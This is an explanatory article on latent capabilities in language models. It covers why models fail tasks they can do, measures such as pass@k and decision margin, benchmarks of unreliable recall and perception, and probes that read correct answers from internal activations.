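# Latent capability in language models: failures on solvable tasks and what changing internal activations shows

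## What does it mean for a language model to be able to do a task it fails?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one piece at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next piece. A sampling program then picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Training sets the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine those probabilities, and they stay fixed afterward. The same weights can produce a wrong answer on one attempt and a right answer on the next, or after a small change of wording, or when the model has room to write out intermediate steps. A latent capability is an ability that the weights support but that does not show on a given attempt. Elicitation is getting a model to show an ability without teaching it that ability.

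Whether a capability is latent or missing matters for safety testing as well as for everyday use. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent capability with little data and computing power. Adding a capability the model lacks takes more information, and the amount is easier to predict.

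*Selective Neuron Amplification* (Akhtar, Pahwa and Arora, 2026) includes "What is 847+293?" among its test questions for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The versions tested, with 117 million and 345 million weights, are tiny by current standards. The correct answer is 1140. Suppose a model answers 1130, as a person would after forgetting to carry the 1 from the units column. The model might have no procedure for addition and have produced a plausible four-digit number. It might have a procedure that arrives at 1140, while other parts of the network favor 1130 more strongly. Or it might have a procedure that works after "847 + 293 =" but isn't triggered when the same sum is phrased as a question.

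These cases all appear as the same wrong number on a scoresheet. The capability is missing if the weights contain no computation that reliably produces the answer under any reasonable conditions of use. If they do contain one but its contribution is too small to determine the output, the explanation is weak activation. Akhtar and colleagues favour weak activation for arithmetic errors of this sort, but the error alone can't establish it.

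### Competence and performance

Linguists have faced a version of this problem. Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of that knowledge on actual occasions. Recorded speech is full of false starts and changes of plan mid-sentence, so someone who inferred the speaker's grammar directly from a recording would get it wrong. Performance would directly reflect competence only in an ideal speaker, free of memory limits and distraction.

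Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction between performance and competence to machines, mainly image classifiers. The most useful part of the argument is about infants and animals. Infants drop their toys with no apparent regard for gravity, which might reflect ignorance or poor motor control. To test them without requiring motor control, psychologists showed infants objects floating without support and objects resting on a surface. The infants stared longer at the floating objects, so they did have some knowledge of gravity. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim sign language in a human household. Nim picked up some words and short phrases but never mastered the syntax. In both cases, researchers removed a suspected obstacle and tested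 again. A failure that persists after this, as Nim's did, is much better evidence that the ability is absent than the original failure.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024) give the standard restatement of the competence–performance distinction for language models in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. To avoid disputes about whether a model "knows" things, they define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet some standard of success under ideal conditions, and performance as how closely its behaviour meets that standard in an experiment. They also describe three kinds of cause that can make a competent model fail.

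One reason a model may fail a task it can do is that the test also requires another skill. Hu and Frank compared two ways of checking whether a model tracks subject–verb agreement: asking it which of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" is better English, and checking which sentence it gives the higher probability. The probability check often gave better results, because answering a question about grammar takes more skill than grammar alone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model that cannot reply in the format of a test about other people's false beliefs may still give the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one.

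Another cause is too little computation. A model does a limited amount of computation before producing each piece of text, and theoretical results show that it cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass. Writing out intermediate steps gives it more passes. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate this with Huginn, an experimental model that can repeat part of its internal processing a number of times set by the user. Huginn has to complete a sentence about someone who was making lamps from glow sticks in mason jars and had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big. It favours "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more, with the same weights and question. Three-digit addition with carries is also sequential, since each column depends on the one to its right.

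The remaining cause, interference between mechanisms, most closely resembles an outweighed addition procedure. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network formed a general algorithm but still did poorly on unseen sums for a while, because memorised question-and-answer pairs interfered. Later training removed them. This shows that such interference can happen, but the network learned a single task from scratch, so the result is weak evidence about why a general-purpose language model gets a particular sum wrong.

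A weakness of this account is that someone has to decide what counts as part of the ability and what counts as an obstacle. Models did well on letter-string puzzles (if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?) but worse when Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked general analogical reasoning. Webb and colleagues accepted the scores but replied that a shuffled alphabet requires the model to count positions, which is a separate weakness. In the addition example, carrying is surely part of the ability, and a model that never carries cannot add. Whether reading the digits correctly is also part of it is more debatable. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) treat the well-known failure to count the r's in "strawberry" as closer to a perceptual limit than a cognitive one, since the model receives the word in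 chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry" and has no direct access to the letters.

A single failure is weak evidence that a model can't do a task. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) notes that the cause may be an unlucky random draw, an ambiguous question, or a scoring script that misread the answer. It proposes grouping similar test items and looking for a stable pattern across the group. A pattern of failures is stronger evidence. Grzankowski and colleagues imagine a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but scores at chance on everyone else's. We would suspect that the tutor reuses questions and the student has memorised the answers.

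### When any success counts

Although failures are easy to excuse, a single success does not prove that a model can do a task. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) imagine a model called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every piece of text at random from its vocabulary. UNIFORM has some chance of writing anything a real model can write. If it used GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 entries, and "1140" were one of them, it would have an even chance of producing "1140" within about 35,000 tries, but nobody would say that it can add.

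Requiring reliability rules out UNIFORM. Harding and Sharadin think most practitioners use roughly this definition: a model can do X if there is some set of conditions (a prompt wording, a sampling method) under which it reliably does X across many questions. They argue that this is still too permissive. A model told "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asked for 23 + 34 will give the correct sum without adding anything. A tester could also work out each answer on a calculator and paste it into the prompt, and any model that can copy would then count as reliably adding. The same method would let a tester attribute almost any ability with a checkable answer to the model.

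They add the condition that the model must be trying. A model can do X if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it is trying to do X, where "trying" means only that aiming at X is the best explanation of its output. To check for trying, they propose changing the input in two ways. The output should change when the tester changes something relevant to the task, and stay the same when the change is irrelevant. For example, a model that correctly answers 1140 to "What is 847+293?" by adding should answer 1141 if 847 is replaced by 848, and should still answer 1140 if the question is reworded as "What is the sum of 847 and 293?" The model ordered to output 57 fails the first check.

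This check works well against copying and lucky guessing, but it gives no clear answer for the model that adds only in some wordings. If the prompt is fixed at "847 + 293 =", that model succeeds reliably, so it counts as able to add. If rewording is treated as an irrelevant change, its answers vary when they shouldn't, so it doesn't even count as "trying". Harding and Sharadin offer the input-changing check as just one way of applying their definition. They accept that behaviour will sometimes leave the matter open, and that researchers may then have to examine and intervene on the model's internal representations.

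Memorisation also makes it hard to say whether a model can do a task. Millière and Rathkopf say that a model relying on a giant lookup table of sums would not be competent at addition, since the table doesn't help with new cases. But a model that had stored the sums of all 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers would pass every possible test of three-digit addition. Harding and Sharadin would probably grant it that narrow ability, since they grant a similar one to a person who can spot forgeries because they have memorised every Ming vase in existence. The two views are compatible if one always states the range of the ability, which here covers three-digit numbers but not addition in general.

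### Four tests of "can do"

Working researchers mostly use blunter tests, and the tests don't agree with each other.

The most lenient standard counts a model as able to do a task if it succeeds at least once in many tries. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ sampled attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p = 0.02$, that chance is 18% for ten tries and 87% for a hundred. Randomly guessing a whole number from 1000 to 1999 has $p = 0.001$, yet it finds the answer at least once in a thousand tries 63% of the time. A pass@k score therefore means little without knowing what guessing would score. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) addresses this by setting two thresholds on $p$. It treats success as practically impossible when $p$ is below a tiny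 value and as reliable when $p$ is above a much higher one. The range between them includes lucky guesses.

A stricter test requires success in most wordings. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present when the model's average score over many questions and prompts is above a baseline and stays there after small changes to either. The second condition matters because an average can hide how much success depends on wording. A model that is always right in four wordings out of ten and always wrong in the other six averages 0.4, the same as a model that is right 40% of the time in every wording. The paper calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (adding a chosen direction to the model's internal activations) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it.

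A model may also succeed after a hint, such as a few worked examples, an instruction to go step by step, or a reminder to carry. According to Harding and Sharadin, worked examples get the model to attempt the right task, while step-by-step prompting makes an attempt more likely to succeed. But some hints do part of the task. "Add 7 and 3, write 0, carry 1" completes a third of the sum, and a model that finishes from there has shown that it can follow a procedure, but not that it knows one itself. A fair hint would be the same for every sum.

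Finally, a tester can train the model a little and see whether the ability appears. Harding and Sharadin note that this strictly speaking produces a different model, but they accept the result as indirect evidence about the original if the training is very light. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovers 95%. It seems unlikely that 100 parameters could hold a whole new skill, but they could activate one the model already has.

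Donoway and colleagues turn this intuition into a measurement. A model's loss on an example is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave the right answer, so a surprising answer costs a lot. Write $\ell_i$ for the loss on training example $i$ just before the model learns from it, and $L$ for the finished model's average loss on fresh examples. The excess description length is

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\ell_i - L),$$

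which is roughly the amount of usable information that the model took in from the training data. Suppose the loss starts 2.9 units above its final level. If it drops all the way after one example, the total is 2.9. If it slides down steadily over a thousand examples, the total is about 1,450. Using this measure, *Bits That Count* (2026) finds that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to comparable performance, sometimes a single example, and arithmetic is among the tasks tested. One complication is that a model may only be learning the answer format in those first examples, and Donoway and colleagues warn that this causes an early drop in loss of its own.

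The tester also checks sums other than 847+293, in case of memorisation. Here is how we would expect the tests to distinguish between the possible explanations for the wrong answer.

| Why the model answers 1130 | Once in many tries | Most wordings | After a fair hint | After light training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure for addition | Passes, given enough tries | Fails | Fails | Fails on new sums |
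| Procedure exists but is outweighed | Passes, often quickly | Fails if the rival wins in most wordings | Often passes | Passes |
| Procedure works only in some wordings | May fail if every try uses a bad wording | Fails if good wordings are rare | Passes if the hint triggers it | Passes |

Hints and light training are fairly good tests of whether a model has any procedure for a task, but poor tests of whether an existing procedure was outweighed or never started. Those last two cases differ only inside the network.

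### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A tokenizer first splits the input into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of words, word fragments and groups of digits. For each token position, the network keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. The model's layers (24 in GPT-2 Medium, which has 345 million weights) run in sequence, and each one computes something from the stream and adds the result back to it.

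Each layer has two main components, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention moves information between positions, which is how information about 847 and 293 reaches the position where the answer will appear. The feed-forward network then processes each position separately. It consists of neurons, 4,096 per layer in GPT-2 Medium and about 98,000 in the whole model. Each neuron computes one number from the stream, its activation $a_i$, and multiplies a fixed output vector $v_i$ by it. The network adds the sum of these products, $\sum_i a_i v_i$ (plus a constant), to the stream.

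After the last layer the model turns the final residual stream into one score for each token in the vocabulary, the logit $z_t$. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t/T}}{\sum_s e^{z_s/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, which the user sets. The lower it is, the more probability goes to the highest-scoring tokens. The sampling program then either draws a token at random according to these probabilities or, in greedy decoding, takes the most probable one.

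Weak activation means that the neurons that compute the sum respond to the question, but what they add to the stream raises the logit of 1140 by less than everything else raises the logit of 1130. Because activations are numbers in a running program, a researcher can change them partway through and see what happens to the answer. This is called an intervention, and it leaves the weights unchanged.

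The line between a model and its conditions of use is partly a matter of convention. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the function from tokens to logits, and count the tokenizer, temperature and sampling method as conditions of use. On that view, changing the temperature cannot give a model an ability or take one away. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) similarly suggests looking for competence in the probabilities a model assigns to pieces of text, and for performance in its responses to prompts. This helps when the answer format is clumsy, but it helps less with the sum, because the probability of 1140 also depends on the wording of the question.

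### Probability, entropy and decision margin

Researchers describe how close a model came to the right answer, or how sure it was, with three quantities that are easy to confuse. Token probability is the probability $p_c$ that the model gives to the correct token. Entropy, $H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$, measures how widely the model spreads its probability over all tokens. It is zero when one token has everything. The decision margin compares the correct token with its strongest rival $r$:

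$$m = \ln p_c - \ln p_r = \frac{z_c - z_r}{T}$$

When the margin is negative, greedy decoding gives the wrong answer. The second form follows because the two probabilities share a denominator, which cancels.

For a simple case, let 1140 be a single token and the temperature 1, and compare three invented models.

| Model | Probability of 1140 | Wrong answers | Entropy (nats) | Decision margin | Greedy answer |
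|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near tie | 0.40 | One at 0.45, one at 0.15 | 1.01 | −0.12 | Wrong |
| Scattered | 0.10 | Ninety at 0.01 each | 4.37 | +2.30 | Right |
| Confidently wrong | 0.02 | One at 0.97, one at 0.01 | 0.15 | −3.88 | Wrong |

The near-tie model assigns the right answer four times the probability that the scattered model does, but greedy decoding from the near-tie model always produces a wrong answer. Only the scattered model answers correctly, and it has by far the highest entropy, while the model furthest from the right answer has the lowest.

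Sampling changes the ranking again. Over ten random draws, the near-tie model produces 1140 at least once with 99% probability, against 65% for the scattered model, so the near-tie model scores higher on pass@10 even though it fails under greedy decoding. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 doubles the near-tie margin to −0.24, but no positive temperature changes its sign.

If a tokenizer splits 1140 into "11" and "40", the wrong answer 1130 begins with the same token, so the decision margin between the two answers must be measured at the second token. A user can compute entropy without knowing the answer to 847 + 293, but needs that answer to compute token probability or decision margin.

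## How often do models fail on tasks they can solve?

The simplest way to catch a model failing a task it can do is to ask it the same easy question several times. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models this way. The benchmark, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, has 544 questions in 136 families, each with a seed question and three close variants. In one question, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and must count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, it must list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

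The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and all five solved every family at least once. Kelly and colleagues also used a much stricter score, which gives a model credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on each of four attempts. The five models averaged 85.8% on that score, so in about one family in seven they gave at least one wrong answer to a kind of question they could also get right.

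The mistakes aren't spread evenly. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If every answer had the same independent chance of being wrong, Astra would get all 16 answers right in only $0.978^{16}$, or 70%, of the families. It did so in 92.4% of them. Its errors must therefore be concentrated in a few families, and probably on particular questions within them. The model may be closer to lacking the ability to answer those questions than its average suggests.

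The scores also overstate how often these models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models current in May and June 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. People also get some of these questions wrong, and Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is lower than the leading models' scores.

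Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 73% of wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. Misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23%. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far less with images than with text and symbols. One plausible explanation is that the network's representation of the image has already lost the relevant detail, such as which mug the steam is coming from, so further reasoning can't recover it.

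Some visual failures persist across repeated attempts. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual perception, all eight models failed 461 of 2,876 questions (16%) in all three runs, for a total of 24 failed attempts per question. These results predate an update that added GPT-6 Astra. If every attempt had a 10% chance of success, at least one of the 24 would succeed 92% of the time, so 24 failures are fairly good evidence against even that level of ability. They are weak evidence against a 2% chance, since all 24 attempts would then fail 62% of the time.

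### Stored facts that a model fails to recall

Factual questions allow a sharper test because a tester can often find a text that probably taught the model the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) built the WikiProfile benchmark from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia, a standard source of training text. They tested 13 models, from the one-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma3 to GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro, which were frontier models when the paper came out in February.

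One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. Calderon and colleagues test whether a model has stored this fact by giving it the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name. In one version the model completes the sentence, and in another it answers a direct question about the missing name. They test whether the model knows the fact by asking four questions without the article. Two ask for the bassist's name in different words, and two give Paterson's name and ask about the band.

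The model answers each question eight times. If $c$ answers are correct and $i$ are incorrect, the grade for question $q$ is

$$g(q) = \frac{c}{c+i}.$$

A fact counts as encoded if the grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two tasks that include the article text. It counts as known if the grade is above 0.5 on all four questions that omit the text. A fact that is encoded but not known fits the definition of a latent capability.

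The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them directly, that is, without first writing out intermediate reasoning ("thinking"). Calderon and colleagues give this share as 25–33% in their introduction and 26–34% in their results. With thinking, the models failed to recall 11–12%. In models trained to use it, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, but only 5–15% of the facts that were not encoded (5–20% in another passage of the paper).

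Small models often fail because they haven't encoded the facts. The smallest Gemma3 failed to encode 85% of the facts, and the largest, with 27 billion weights, failed to encode 23%. In larger models, a larger share of the errors involved facts that the models had encoded.

Rare facts, meaning those from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages, were especially hard to recall. These are the results for Gemini-3-Pro, with recall as a share of encoded facts:

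| Facts from | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled directly or with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most visited pages | 99.5% | 84.6% | 95.9% |
| Least visited pages | 94.5% | 63.3% | 83.4% |

Reverse questions were also harder. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. In multiple-choice form, however, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. The models could pick the right band from a list even when they couldn't name it.

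Part of the gap between encoding and knowledge comes from the scoring rule. A fact needs one pass out of two to count as encoded, but four out of four to count as known. A hypothetical model that passes each question independently, 95% of the time for popular facts and 85% for rare ones, would encode 99.8% of the popular facts and 97.8% of the rare ones, but know only 81% and 52%. This closely resembles the pattern in the table, even though the model has no special difficulty with recall. Independence is an extreme assumption, because a model that fails one phrasing will often fail the other, so the rule probably explains only some of the gap. The benefit from thinking is more reliable evidence, because Calderon and colleagues used the same four questions and scoring rule with thinking on and off.

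The article text might also supply the answer, so Calderon and colleagues made sure the missing name doesn't appear in the text the model receives, and they had Gemini-2.5-Pro screen out facts that were trivial or guessable. They also turned thinking off for the encoding tasks so the model couldn't reason at length to work out the answer. They made no article-based version of the reverse questions because the article often contains the answer, frequently as its title.

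These precautions rule out copying but don't fully rule out informed guessing. An article about a Glasgow band from 1985 narrows down the possible bassists. Such clues can't help a weak model much, since the smallest Gemma3 encoded at most 15% of the facts, but a stronger model like GPT-5 might infer more from them. A good control would use articles about events after a model's training ended. The model could complete those only by guessing or inference, so its score would give a rough estimate of how much of the 95–98% is guesswork.

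Some apparent failures came from bad questions. Calderon and colleagues checked by hand 237 facts for which four leading models had all failed at least one question, and discarded 43 (18%) as low quality. This is a reason to slightly discount failures that models share on other benchmarks.

### Repeated sampling and lucky guesses

Whether a model "can" solve a problem depends heavily on how a tester scores repeated attempts. Suppose a model answers correctly in five of six attempts. Any four of those attempts include at least one right answer, so the estimated pass@4 is 100%. But only a third of the possible sets of four avoid the wrong answer, so the estimated chance of getting all four right is 33%. Pass@k is the right measure if someone can check the answers and keep a good one, as with a program that has to pass a set of tests, but it is a poor guide to what a user will get from asking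 once.

Guessing also raises pass@k scores, most obviously on multiple-choice questions. In WikiProfile, Calderon and colleagues shuffled the four options so that each position held the right answer in exactly two of the eight attempts. A model that always answered "A" would be right twice on every question, so it would score 100% on pass@8 and fail every question under the majority rule. A model that picked at random would get at least one of the eight attempts right 90% of the time, but a majority right less than 3% of the time.

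Asking for free-form answers makes lucky guesses less likely, because a model is unlikely to give "Bobby Paterson" by chance. It helps much less when only a few answers are plausible. If a picture could reasonably contain two to six mugs without steam, four random guesses will include the right number 59% of the time. Requiring the model to also solve close variants of the task guards better against guessing. With five plausible answers each time, a guesser would get all 16 answers in one of Kelly and colleagues' families right about once in 150 billion tries.

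A tester can also read the model's working and count an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. This rules out attempts where two mistakes in a long calculation cancel out, or where the model writes nonsense and then happens to pick the right number. The check is imperfect because the steps a model writes down don't always reflect the computation that produced its answer.

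Guessing matters for the WikiProfile results too, because thinking could help just by making a model's answers more varied. A model that gave the same wrong answer eight times might give several different answers after thinking, two of them right. Its pass@8 would go from failure to success without any better access to the fact. Calderon and colleagues therefore measured both how often models were right at least once and how often they were right nearly every time. For the GPT-5 and Gemini models, thinking improved both. For the Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights, which weren't specially trained to think, it raised the chance of at least one right answer but made the models less consistently right. More varied answers are therefore a fairly good explanation for the Gemma3 results, but not for those of the stronger models.

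The stronger models might still be inferring answers instead of recalling them. A model that had never stored where Oasis played its first show might infer that it was the Boardwalk, because Oasis came from Manchester and the Boardwalk was a Manchester club that hosted new bands. Calderon and colleagues think recall is more likely, because their facts don't require several steps of reasoning and thinking rarely helps a model produce a fact it hasn't encoded. They concede that a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it. Recall is still the more likely explanation for facts this simple, but the experiment doesn't prove it.

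### Supplying the earlier steps

Many tasks have several steps, and an early mistake can make the final answer wrong even if the model does the other steps correctly. A model that puts views of a scene in the wrong order may be bad at reasoning about time, or it may have misjudged the camera's viewpoint. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (Hu, Potetz and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases by giving the model the answers to the earlier steps and checking whether it still fails.

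Hu and colleagues' benchmark, CADET, breaks 10 tasks involving images and video into 46 smaller ones and records which depend on which. For each small task, annotators wrote a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Hu and colleagues then measured a model's accuracy with no help, with the correct answers to all the prerequisites in the prompt, and with wrong answers in their place. If accuracy is low without help but high with correct prerequisites, the model's errors come mostly from the earlier steps. If accuracy stays low even with correct prerequisites, the model is probably weak at the step itself.

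In one task with six parts, supplying the answer to a single part raised accuracy on the final question from 0.27 to 0.65. As a share of the original failures, that is

$$\frac{0.65-0.27}{1-0.27} = 0.52,$$

so this one answer rescued about half of them. It wasn't the part with the lowest accuracy. A tester who had scored each part separately and blamed the weakest would have picked the wrong one.

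Giving 12 frontier models correct prerequisites raised their accuracy on cognitive tasks, which require higher-level reasoning, from 0.41 to 0.72 and removed 54% of the errors. On spatial and temporal tasks, 72% to 75% of the errors remained. Without the prerequisites, cognitive tasks had looked like the models' weakest area.

However, wrong prerequisites also improved performance on cognitive tasks in 10 of the 12 models. False information can't correct an early error, so some of the benefit must come from how the prompt lays out the task. Part of that 54% may therefore reflect trouble breaking the problem into steps rather than errors in the steps themselves. On perception and spatial tasks, wrong prerequisites made every model worse, as one would expect if the models were using the information.

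A correct answer after help also doesn't show that the model can do the whole task, because the supplied steps may be part of the ability being tested. For example, a hint might supply the carries in 847 + 293. The test can't show whether the model's ability to do those steps is latent or missing. Failure after help also leaves some doubt about whether the model lacks the ability, because the tester may have overlooked a prerequisite.

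A model's behaviour can't show why an attempt failed. If a model names the wrong bassist when asked directly and the right one after thinking, the stored fact may have been outweighed in the first run, or it may never have been triggered. Every test described here changes the prompt or draws another sample, so its evidence comes from a different run. To find out what happened in the failed run, a researcher has to look at its activations.

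## Can the right answer be read inside a model that gives a wrong one?

To look for an answer inside a model, researchers usually use a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property from the model's activations. To build one for addition, a researcher could give a model finished sums, half of them wrong, and record the residual stream at the last token of each. In a real model, each recording would contain thousands of numbers, but suppose it contained two.

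| Text given to the model | Activations | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 847 + 293 = 1140 | (3, 1) | Right |
| 847 + 293 = 1130 | (1, 2) | Wrong |
| 365 + 178 = 543 | (2, 2) | Right |
| 365 + 178 = 533 | (0, 1) | Wrong |

The simplest probe subtracts the average for the wrong answers, (0.5, 1.5), from the average for the right ones, (2.5, 1.5). The difference, $w = (2, 0)$, is the direction that separates them. A new set of activations $h$ then gets the score

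$$s = w \cdot h + b,$$

where $b = -3$ puts zero halfway between the two averages. The researcher tests the probe on sums it has not seen. If "512 + 209 = 721" produces (2.2, 0.7), the score is 1.4 and the probe labels the sum right. If "512 + 209 = 711" produces (0.9, 1.9), the score is −1.2 and the label is wrong. Many studies use logistic regression instead, which chooses $w$ and $b$ to make the training labels as probable as possible.

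Testing the classifier on unseen sums is essential. The residual stream of Llama 3 8B has 4,096 numbers per position, so a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling of up to about 4,000 examples, including a random one. Besides accuracy, studies often report AUROC (or AUC), the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

### Facts that models rank correctly but don't write

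In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) used a probe to test whether models hold more facts than they express. They asked the instruction-tuned versions of three open-weight models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. The answers to these questions are hard to guess and easy to grade.

They define knowledge as ranking right answers above wrong ones. Let $A$ be the right answers to a question, which may be several wordings of one name, and $W$ the plausible wrong ones. For any method $S$ of scoring answers,

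$$K = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (a, a') \text{ with } S(a) > S(a')}{|A| \cdot |W|}, \quad a \in A,\ a' \in W.$$

Gekhman and colleagues computed $K$ with three scores from the model's output: the probability of writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of calling the answer correct when asked. The internal score came from a linear probe on the hidden state after the model had read the question and answer. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a higher average $K$ than any output score.

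To collect candidate answers, they sampled 1,000 per question, had another model grade them, and added the reference answer if it was missing. One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma's scores were:

| Candidate | Grade | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
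| Volvo Buses | Right | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Right | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | Wrong | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | Wrong | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | Wrong | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | Wrong | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **$K$** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Only the probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, though it scores "Volvo" only slightly above "BMW Group". It also gives all six candidates a probability below 50%, so it would have rejected every one if used as a yes-or-no classifier.

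The probe beat every output score for all three models on all four kinds of question. Its $K$ was on average 40% higher than that of the best output score (57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama). In a smaller test of Qwen3-32B, with 200 samples per question, the gap was 12.5%.

On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's samples were wrong. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the added reference answer above every wrong candidate, even though the model had never produced a right one. That share falls to 7.2% when it includes only questions where the model's probability of writing the reference answer was also below 1%.

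Luck could explain some of these cases. With six candidates, a random ranking puts a given answer first one time in six. But the grading totals that Gekhman and colleagues report imply that spouse questions had more than 200 candidates each on average, so a lucky first place should be rare there. A bigger worry is that the probe might score names higher for being well formed, since the added answers came from the database Wikidata and the other candidates were sampled from the model. Adding wrong names from Wikidata would test this.

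Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among 1,000 samples raised accuracy only slightly, from 21.2% under greedy decoding to 23.7%. Perfect selection would have reached 44.3%, so the probe missed the right answer in almost half the questions where the model had produced one.

How much knowledge looks hidden also depends on how well the output is tested for it. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) tested a mean-difference probe on three multiple-choice knowledge benchmarks in 12 models with 1.2 to 14.8 billion weights. In all 36 combinations of model and benchmark, the probe scored 3.4 to 26.0 points lower than the best method based on the model's choice of letter. But it beat cloze scoring, which uses the probability of the answer's text, in 34 of the 36.

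That result fits Gekhman and colleagues' finding that the probability of writing an answer understates the knowledge a model holds, and it suggests that letting the model compare the options closes much of the gap. The results don't strictly conflict, since Gekhman and colleagues used more obscure facts and showed the model one answer at a time. But by "hidden" they mean hidden from three particular output scores, and a better prompt might shrink the gap.

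The exception was TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, where the probe beat the output in 11 of 12 models, by up to 41.3 points. But a probe direction obtained without the questions, from the answers alone, recovered 96% of the probe's accuracy. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from how true the answer looks on its own.

### Signals that accompany a wrong answer

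Gekhman and colleagues applied their probe to a run in which the right answer was already part of the input. The result shows that Gemma's activations distinguish "Volvo Buses" from "BMW" when both answers are supplied, but not that anything corresponding to "Volvo Buses" was active while the model was writing "BMW".

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, used a probe to read the activations of the failed run at the last token of the question. They tested it on 80 yes-or-no questions whose stated evidence contradicts common sense, such as one set in a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. They had trained the probe only on questions where evidence and common sense agree, so a probe that had learned common sense would get these 80 wrong. In eight models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, the probe recovered the answer supported by the evidence at least 96.9% of the time, while the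 models' own answers were right only 35% to 52.5% of the time.

This is much closer to a latent capability, but it doesn't hold for every kind of wrong answer. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) looked inside models trained to reason at length for a signal of whether a written solution is logically valid. A probe trained on cases where the model judged validity correctly reached 89% accuracy on new cases of that kind. On flawed solutions that the model had judged valid, it fell below chance. In its training cases, the truth and the model's verdict always matched, so the probe could have learned either. But a second probe, whose training data included such flawed solutions, did hardly better than chance on them, so the right verdict was not linearly readable in those cases.

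Not all models judge validity poorly, either. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reports that Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 models classified arguments correctly 81% to 91% of the time without written reasoning. With written reasoning, all ten models tested exceeded 89%.

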